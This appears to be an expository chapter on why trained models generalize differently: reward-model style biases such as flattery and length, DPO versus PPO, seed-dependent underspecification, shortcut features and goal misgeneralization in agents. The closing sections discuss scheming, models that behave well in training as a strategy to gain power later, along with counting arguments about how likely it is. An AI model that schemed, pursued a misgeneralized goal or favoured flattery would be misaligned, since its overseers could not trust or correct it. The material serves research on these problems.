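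Models can often still produce the alternatives after training. Asking models for five replies with their probabilities, instead of a single reply, increased the variety of their creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In one comparison, this recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before it learned from human preferences.

### Length, lists and flattery

Raters also tend to favour certain styles. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one reply had a structured format, such as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For replies with technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

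If nothing else explained these choices, a reward model would fit them best with a bonus of log(65.5/34.5) = 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 points for jargon. At β = 0.05, the jargon bonus alone would multiply the odds of a jargon-laden reply by 34. The structure bonus would multiply the odds of a structured reply by about 370,000, although about a third of the raters' choices favoured the less structured reply.

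The researchers then had a language model rewrite replies to strengthen one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. Four reward models gave the more structured version a higher score in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. These figures count only which version scores higher, not by how much, so the 89.5% does not necessarily mean that the reward models greatly exaggerate the raters' habit. A reward model with a bonus of exactly 0.64 for structure would score the structured version higher every time if the two were otherwise equal. People who judged the same rewritten pairs preferred structure about as often as the reward models did.

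The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for other features. On pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. People came closest to a tie on flattery, choosing the more flattering reply about half the time, while large language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. An overseer who replaces human raters with such a judge may therefore introduce a preference that the raters, as a group, did not have.

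Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove these preferences by adding training pairs in which the rejected reply had an exaggerated stylistic feature. The average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the drop coming from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement over structure and flattery rose by about four or five points, because the reward models had not overvalued these features to begin with and the new pairs pushed the models too far against them. Correcting a reward model this way therefore requires knowing whether people like or dislike a feature, and how strongly.

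Style can also outweigh real differences in quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a test of 12 biases, including those towards length, attractive formatting and flattery. They added features such as these to existing comparisons and counted only cases that a judge had originally decided correctly, so a change of verdict could not come from a simple lack of knowledge. All the types of judge they tested showed substantial biases, and training on examples of the biases reduced them. (Reward models for robots can latch on to irrelevant features in a similar way.)

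### Comparisons without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) might seem to avoid the problem, because it has no separate reward model. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, explain the derivation. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the reward in a known way, so the formula can be solved for the reward:

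r = β log(p/π_ref) + constant.

The constant is the same for all replies to a prompt, so it disappears when two rewards are subtracted. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the overseer prefers A to B:

σ(β log(p_A/π_A) − β log(p_B/π_B)).

DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the overseer's choices. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, which also has to extrapolate.

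Suppose the cup robot's comparisons include only deliveries on the left and failures, and the overseer prefers the deliveries 88% of the time, which implies a gap of two points. At β = 1, a policy then minimises the DPO loss if its ratio of left deliveries to failures is about 2.1 to 1, however often it takes the right-hand route. A policy with 68% left, 32% failure and no trips on the right meets this condition, and so does one with 90% right, 6.8% left and 3.2% failure. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the general rule that a policy can minimise the DPO loss and still behave arbitrarily outside the data.

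Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) leaves more freedom than the usual procedure, in which a reward model guides reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, they use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient algorithm. They prove that every policy PPO could ideally reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not ones PPO could ideally reach.

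In their counterexample, the reference policy gives two replies 50% probability each and a third reply 0%. The only comparison in the training data favours the first reply over the second. A policy that gives 10% to the first reply and 90% to the third minimises DPO's loss, because it gives the second no probability. PPO cannot reach this policy, since the KL penalty for using the third reply would be infinite.

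The example depends on that zero probability. A softmax gives every reply a nonzero probability, so a reward model could in principle score the third reply high enough for PPO to choose it 90% of the time as well. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever some reward function minimises the reward-model loss. No finite reward function minimises it in the counterexample, because widening the gap between the first two replies' rewards always lowers the loss.

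In theory, PPO and DPO leave much the same choices open to the policy, but they settle those choices differently. In PPO, the policy generates new replies during training, the reward model scores each one, and the KL penalty applies to them. Basic DPO evaluates only the replies in its dataset, so the probability of every other reply changes as a side effect.

### Where the probability goes

Fisch and colleagues prove that this side effect can be extreme. If each reply appears in only one comparison and the policy can adjust every probability freely, DPO drives the probability of the rejected replies to zero, but the preferred replies may keep only a tiny positive probability. Nearly all the remaining probability can go to replies that never appear in the data. Changing β affects how quickly training reaches this outcome but does not rule it out.

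In practice, the probability of the preferred replies often falls. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from most replies to the one that was already most likely. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers trained a small model on correct and incorrect replies but left its most likely reply out of the data. DPO made that reply even more likely, which is harmful if the reply is wrong. When the comparisons don't cover a behaviour, the starting model's tendencies can again determine whether the trained model adopts it.

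Xu and colleagues found that DPO and PPO gave very different results when the data did not match the replies the model tended to give. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on comparisons about safety. It gave safe replies 41.6% of the time before training, 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. When they first taught the model to imitate safe replies from the dataset, DPO reached 71.8%. When they also had the model generate new replies, used a reward model to label them, and repeated this four times, DPO reached 99.9%, although its replies were less helpful than those from PPO. Better coverage of the model's own behaviour evidently helped, but it required a reward model, which DPO is designed to avoid.

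These results do not show that PPO is better in general. Xu and colleagues had to tune it carefully. On introductory programming problems, their untuned version cut a model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while the tuned version raised it to 44.4%. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs some cases where DPO beats reinforcement learning and others where it does worse. A flexible reward model can make the result worse overall if the policy is too limited to match it, while in other cases DPO stays at the reference policy and reinforcement learning finds the optimum.

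Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference policy does not lean too strongly towards the behaviour that people reject. The cup robot at β = 0.5 violates this condition, since it still goes left more often although right scores higher. But given the overseer's exact percentages, DPO would arrive at the same 38% for right. The condition therefore seems to mark the point at which both methods fail to favour the preferred behaviour, not the point at which their results differ.

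Fisch and colleagues propose a way to limit this freedom. They train several reward models that all fit the comparisons reasonably well, then train the policy to improve as much as possible under whichever model is least favourable. This performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and better on biased data. Suppose the cup robot already succeeds every time, and one plausible reward model scores right 0.1 points higher while another scores left 0.1 points higher. Any change to the robot's 2:1 split would lose points under one of the two models, so the robot would keep that split.

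## Why do models with the same test score behave differently in use?

Reward models with nearly equal test scores can favour different replies. Simpler systems, such as image classifiers, can also behave differently despite similar scores. A classifier learns from correctly labelled pictures, without a reward model or exploration. If several solutions fit the labels equally well, which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, including chance elements of training such as the starting weights.

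### Two weights

In the smallest example, a model has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are features of the input. In every training example, both features equal 1 and the right answer is 1, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The error here, (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). If it starts at (0.6, 0), the sum is 0.4 too low, so each weight gains 0.2 and training ends at (0.8, 0.2).

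The two models would make the same predictions on more examples of the same kind, but for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, one predicts 0.5 and the other 0.8. The data determined the sum of the weights, and their difference came from the starting point because this training method never changes it. Another method might change the difference. For example, with a small penalty on large weights (0.01 times the sum of their squares), training from either start ends at about (0.498, 0.498).

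In deep networks, the update to one weight depends on many others, and training uses random batches of data, so no such simple quantity stays fixed. But the starting point still influences a network that fits its training data perfectly, and the training method affects how strong that influence is.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image classifier from random starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent in small steps, the network fitted over 99.5% of the training images from every start, but its accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap shrank to 4.3 points. A well-tuned standard recipe,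 with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, removed it.

These figures are averages over several seeds. They show that good training methods can cancel the effect of the size of the starting weights, but they don't show that individual runs end up behaving the same way.

### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Developers set this data aside before training, so it comes from the same source as the training data. The models may still behave very differently on data from elsewhere, much as the cup robot's two rules agreed on an empty table but could differ in other situations.

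"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a standard epidemic model to show how models that fit the same data can make different predictions. In this model, early infections grow at the rate b − 1/D, where b is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference, so a growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both b = 0.3 with D = 10 and b = 0.7 with D = 2. At the epidemic's peak, 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 4.5% with the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

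For deep networks, the researchers trained the same system many times, changing only the random seed or a similarly minor detail. They checked that all the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test, then stress-tested behaviour that it did not cover.

In image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common classifier, from scratch. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, which all started from the same pretrained version. (Fine-tuning is further training on a specific task.) The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

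| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. Accuracy varied much less on images of objects in unusual settings, but an average pair of copies still disagreed on 51% of them, compared with 16% of ordinary images.

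The medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Small samples produce more variation by chance, and there were only 287 such photographs, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions varied more than expected on one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With four tests, there is about an 11% chance of at least one such result by luck, and D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

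Researchers pretrained BERT, a leading language model of its time, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared each model's similarity ratings for "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the gap in these two ratings and the share of women in the profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model.

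In a second task, the models had to work out which person a pronoun referred to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Good performance therefore did not require a strong gender association. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so fine-tuning had not erased the influence of the pretraining seed.

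### When the training data favour the wrong solution

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. The ink helps to predict the diagnosis in photographs, so a model that ignores it will score lower on the ordinary test. Every well-trained copy should then rely on the ink and do worse on photographs without it. In underspecification, the test rates different behaviours equally, but here it favours the one that does worse in use, as a wrong reward would.

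As with tied behaviours, results that vary between seeds suggest that training did not determine which behaviour the model learned. But if all the copies fail a stress test in the same way, the cause may be either a mismatch or a shared inductive bias. New seeds also produce only some of the models that would fit the data, so other methods deliberately train models to differ.

### Which of two equally good features does a network use?

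Suppose x₁ in the two-weight model is always 2 instead of 1. The weights must then satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes w₁ twice as fast as w₂ and ends at (0.4, 0.2). The first feature contributes 0.8 to the prediction and the second 0.2, although either alone could predict the answer perfectly. A method that changed both weights at the same speed would end at (⅓, ⅓), with contributions of ⅔ and ⅓.

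In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They created data with two features that were each right 90% of the time, one numerically larger than the other. The networks relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would. When it was 64 times as large as the other, they still over-relied on it even if it was right only 85% of the time.

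This bias grew with the depth of the network and was nearly absent in linear models. The two-weight model is linear and does favour the larger feature, but its features always agree. In the data from Hermann and colleagues, the features sometimes disagreed, so a linear model has only one best fit.

In practice, a shortcut's availability and reliability are hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rose with reliability.

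*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled comparison in which several cues predict the label equally well. In a simplified version of the design, small red squares have label 1, medium green ellipses label 2 and large blue triangles label 3. A network can label every training picture correctly using colour, shape or size alone. Testing it on a large red ellipse shows which cue it uses. It will answer 1 if it uses colour, 2 if it uses shape and 3 if it uses size.

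The researchers tested three types of network on colour, shape, size and orientation, with ten sets of starting weights for each type. All three types relied on colour far more than on any other cue. On a test that included every combination of cues, the networks' answers matched the colour nearly 100% of the time. Two types matched each of the other cues only about 33% of the time, the rate expected if those cues had no influence. The third type also made some use of size, shape and orientation. When colour no longer indicated the label, the networks mainly used size.

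On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No single cue explained all their answers, so they probably also used something the researchers had not labelled.

The networks could learn the neglected cues, and did when the training data included mixed pictures with the appropriate labels. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity. According to the theory they draw on, far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. Colour is simple in this sense because one pixel is enough to identify an object's colour, whereas its shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

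### Easy features in reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, looked for the same tendency in GPT-2. They rewarded the model for continuing a film review in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature, and in a negative tone if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a high rating out of 10. The word "review", a spurious feature, appeared in exactly the same training prompts, so the model could get full reward by relying on either feature.

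Both rules produce the same continuations throughout training, so neither exploration nor the reward model can favour one over the other. That leaves inductive bias as the explanation for which rule the model learns.

Before reinforcement learning, Cruz and colleagues measured how easily the model could extract each feature. They used description length, which is roughly the number of bits a classifier built on the model needs to learn to detect the feature, so fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract. They then tested the trained policy on prompts with only one of the two features. Its average reward was higher when the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one. The researchers describe this correlation as statistically significant but do not give its coefficient. They report similar patterns for a larger version of GPT-2 and for a task about toxic language.

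They also added training prompts that contained only the spurious feature, as evidence against relying on it. The last column shows how large a share of the training prompts these had to be before the policy earned a high reward on new prompts of that kind:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for target | Bits for spurious | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 0% |
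| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 907 | 171 | 50% |

The harder the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the more evidence training needed. In the last row, the policy seems to have learned to write negative text after every prompt, which was the right response to 75% of the training prompts at that setting, so the 50% isn't evidence that it learned to count spaces.

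Results were also mixed on prompts that contained only the target feature. In several tasks, the policy learned to ignore the spurious feature but did not learn to use the target feature. The experiment covered small models and a few feature pairs, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which training had clearly failed. The results support the idea that easily extracted features have an advantage in reinforcement learning too, but give little evidence of how large that advantage is in current systems.

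### Stable and arbitrary preferences

The preference for colour is stable across nearly all runs, but the strength of BERT's gender associations is arbitrary because it changes with the seed. In the two-weight model, doubling x₁ makes every run rely more on the first feature, while a random starting point shifts each run's result in a different direction.

A developer can predict a stable preference from the architecture and training data, or observe it in one trained model and expect it in the next. If a preference is arbitrary, the developer can at best use the architecture and data to predict how often each outcome occurs, and so has to test the particular model that people will use. It can take many training runs to tell a stable preference from an arbitrary one. If a quarter of all runs produced the less common preference, ten runs would still all produce the more common one about 6%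 of the time.

The direction of a preference can be stable while its strength is arbitrary. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training at which small language models do worse than chance on sentences that repeat a name. All nine runs of one model went through this stage, but their accuracy at the lowest point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. (Seeds can also affect which goal an agent learns to pursue.)

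Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found both kinds of trait in the same system. They fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, with different seeds:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Reasons in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | Yes |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | Yes |
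| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | Yes |

The examples of reasoning in the training data were in Greek, and all three runs unsurprisingly adopted the language. The logic scores were much less stable. In one comparison, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before discovering that changing the seed could have a larger effect than any of those differences.

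### Do larger models vary less?

A preference that is arbitrary in small models can become stable in larger ones. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share in the successful group grew with network size.

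Pretrained language models showed a similar pattern. The researchers replaced the last layers with random weights, using 80 seeds, and trained the models further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some models with half a billion parameters learned to answer in the required format, while others scored close to zero. All 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters reached at least roughly the level of random guessing.

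Next-word predictions also become more alike as models get larger, at least among small models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared training runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the runs became more similar as they all learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context. Runs of the larger models slowly converged again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". On rare words, they ended further apart than they had started.

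Average scores can hide such differences. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 runs of models in the same size range and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. But agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If four possible answers are equally common, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Only two runs were clear outliers, both among the largest models, and their training had become temporarily unstable.

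Results for models with over a billion parameters are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across random seeds, even when all runs saw the data in the same order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that models with three billion parameters had similar average scores across three seeds (54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%), but a spread of 1.6 points on a test of grammar. The two studies used different data and tests, so the difference in model size may not explain the contrast.

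Evidence from much larger models is indirect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. This would fit a growing role for stable preferences, but the study compared different models, not repeated runs of one. Repeated pretraining is expensive, and even the ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) are small by current standards.

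Repeating only the later stages of training takes less compute, but it leaves out a large source of variation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks on statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities, without showing them the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between cities, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on groups that mixed the two.

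The final pretraining losses, which measure how well the networks predicted the text, were all within 5% of each other, but each network's best accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Most networks did well on new groups of the familiar kind, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the networks again with 14 seeds each, the results varied much less, except for networks on the border between success and failure.

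The difference came from the internal map of the cities that each network had formed. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to copy the internal representations of a good one, and their accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good network's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%, although their predictions became more like the good network's. Copying internal representations also improved reasoning in language models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but only when the representations came from the deeper layers.

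Pretraining loss was a poor guide to which networks would do well. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 best on the mixed groups, about as many as expected by chance.

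## Which goal does an agent learn when several fit its training?

An agent that relies on the wrong feature can keep all its skills and use them for the wrong purpose, whereas a classifier that does so mislabels pictures. For example, the cup robot that learned to take the shortest way across an empty table could later skilfully carry its coffee over a laptop.

An agent may learn an unintended goal when that goal and the intended one earn the same, correct reward throughout training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that if a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in new situations. The result does not establish how likely this is.

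This section follows Shah and colleagues in using "goal" to describe behaviour. A system has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. They attribute a failure to a wrong goal only if the system could still achieve the intended one, because otherwise the failure is one of ability.

### The coin at the end of the level

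Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. The researchers put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" always earned the same reward.

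They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and larger shares helped more. With these levels included, always running to the end no longer earns as much reward as getting the coin, but the loss is at most 2% of the available reward.

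A small amount of evidence against the wrong goal does not always stop an agent from learning it. In a second experiment, the agent was a mouse that looked for cheese in a maze, and the cheese was at first always in the top right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

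The coin still had some influence on the CoinRun agent's behaviour even when it was never moved during training. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident, and their agent reached the real coin somewhat more often than that.

To tell a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by fixed responses to its immediate surroundings. In a simple grid world, a path to the goal's old position was about eight million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the fixed-response one. The fixed-response explanation fitted better for a path that mostly wandered at random.

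### Two goals in one agent

An agent can also learn a goal because it was a useful step towards the reward. In another of their games, the mouse earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the mouse often collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of them were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game in which the test levels have at most three reachable chests, so a fourth key in the mouse's inventory is a sign that it has learned the wrong goal.

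The CoinRun agent may not have learned a single goal. Its actor chooses the moves, while its critic predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them.

The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour fits "go right" and the critic's predictions fit "reach the wall", so the same rewards and levels had produced two different rules, neither of which was "reach the coin".

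### A bad guide and a needless question

The coin experiment was designed to produce a failure, but Shah and colleagues found one in an existing system. Its agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing them for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it.

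When the researchers substituted a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which showed that it was losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skills and got stuck, which did less damage than skilfully following the wrong partner.

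Their language-model example involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in its prompt. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. These samples fit the rule "ask for whatever is unknown", but also "ask at least one question before answering".

Gopher generated the right number of questions for expressions with one or three unknowns. But for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it generated the question "What's 6?" The model's weights did not change during this test, so the choice between the two rules must have come from what it had learned before.

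Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account shows only that either goal could result. They say that predicting which one will result requires a better understanding of inductive bias.

### Colour, shape and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues seemed to have found one such bias. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, consistent with what Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

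Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and first noticed a flaw in the test. The game shrinks its pictures from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives them. This made the red line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent could not have seen the line.

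They therefore built a simpler maze with pure colours, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible in the agent's view. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. As in the original result, the first agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The researchers then trained 100 agents with different random seeds, which also changed the training levels, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour can't explain this, because neither line is yellow.

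They propose an explanation based on how the agent receives its pictures, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent could find the training goal through either of those channels. An agent that relied on the red channel would not detect a green line, so it would go to the yellow gem, while one that relied on the green channel would detect both.

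However, colour channels can't be the whole explanation. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that prefers the line must also respond to something else, presumably shape.

The researchers suspected that the coloured textures behind the maze made some channels more useful than others. They trained another 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

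If colour channels explain the choices, agents that prefer the green line to the red line make little use of the red channel, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference did predict the second, but with an R² of 0.56, it left 44% of the variation between agents unexplained. Contrary to the prediction, one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem.

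Another result fits the explanation poorly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one colour channel shows the goal. They expected no misgeneralization, but the agents split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

### What one trained agent can show

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rare behaviours by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and testing each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

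A behaviour that appears in one agent of 512 could have a true frequency anywhere between about one in 20,000 and one in 90. If the true frequency is one in 512, a developer would need about 1,500 training runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. The researchers searched a large set of measurements for anything unusual, so some agents were likely to be unique in some way. It is more worrying that an ordinary test would have missed them, since the first agent was just as good as the others at reaching its training goal.

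These results show two ways that an explanation drawn from a single trained agent can fail. The agent may be unusual, which training more agents will reveal. Or its behaviour may be typical but the explanation wrong. Nearly every agent in the first experiment preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so repeating that test with more seeds would only have strengthened the mistaken belief in a general preference for colour. A new test, with a green line, was needed to distinguish that explanation from the alternative.

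Likewise, a detailed study of one agent's internal workings may correctly explain why that agent goes to the gem but not apply to another agent trained the same way.

### Counting the goals that fit

Training hundreds of agents is impractical for the largest models, so it would be useful to predict the learned goal by reasoning alone. One idea is to count the goals of each kind that fit the training and expect the agent to learn a goal of the most numerous kind. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea as it applies to hidden motives. He uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later.

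A schemer and an honest model can behave identically throughout training. Moving the coin would not let an overseer tell them apart, because a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, as long as that helped it get through training.

According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward. The reasoning is that a model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting coins in the current level, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve them all.

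Carlsmith doubts this version because training may favour one kind of model over another, regardless of how many of each are possible. Similarly, a person who prefers Mexican food may still eat it in a neighbourhood where Chinese restaurants outnumber Mexican ones ten to one. If schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to one, but each training step could halve the remaining options, 100 extra steps would cancel the advantage, and a large training run may have over a million steps.

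Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which holds that scheming deserves to be taken seriously because there are many ways to end up with a schemer and nobody knows which kind of model training favours. Partly on this basis, *Scheming AIs* puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and has learned from long real-world tasks by standard methods.

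In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. If every function that fits the 992 problems were equally likely, the network would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts, but networks trained on this task do generalize.

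A network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. Those networks scored below 53% on a test where chance was 50%, while networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is not equally likely to produce every solution that fits the data, and they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

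### What should be counted?

In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied that the addition example should be based on counting settings of a network's weights instead of functions. In their view, as in the theory that Scimeca and colleagues draw on, simple functions have far more of these settings than complicated ones.

Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits, and the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs contain the rule. A table of the training answers takes 50 bits, so only 2^50 programs contain the table. Programs with the rule outnumber those with the table by about a billion to one, so counting programs predicts that the learner will generalize, whereas counting functions predicted that it would not.

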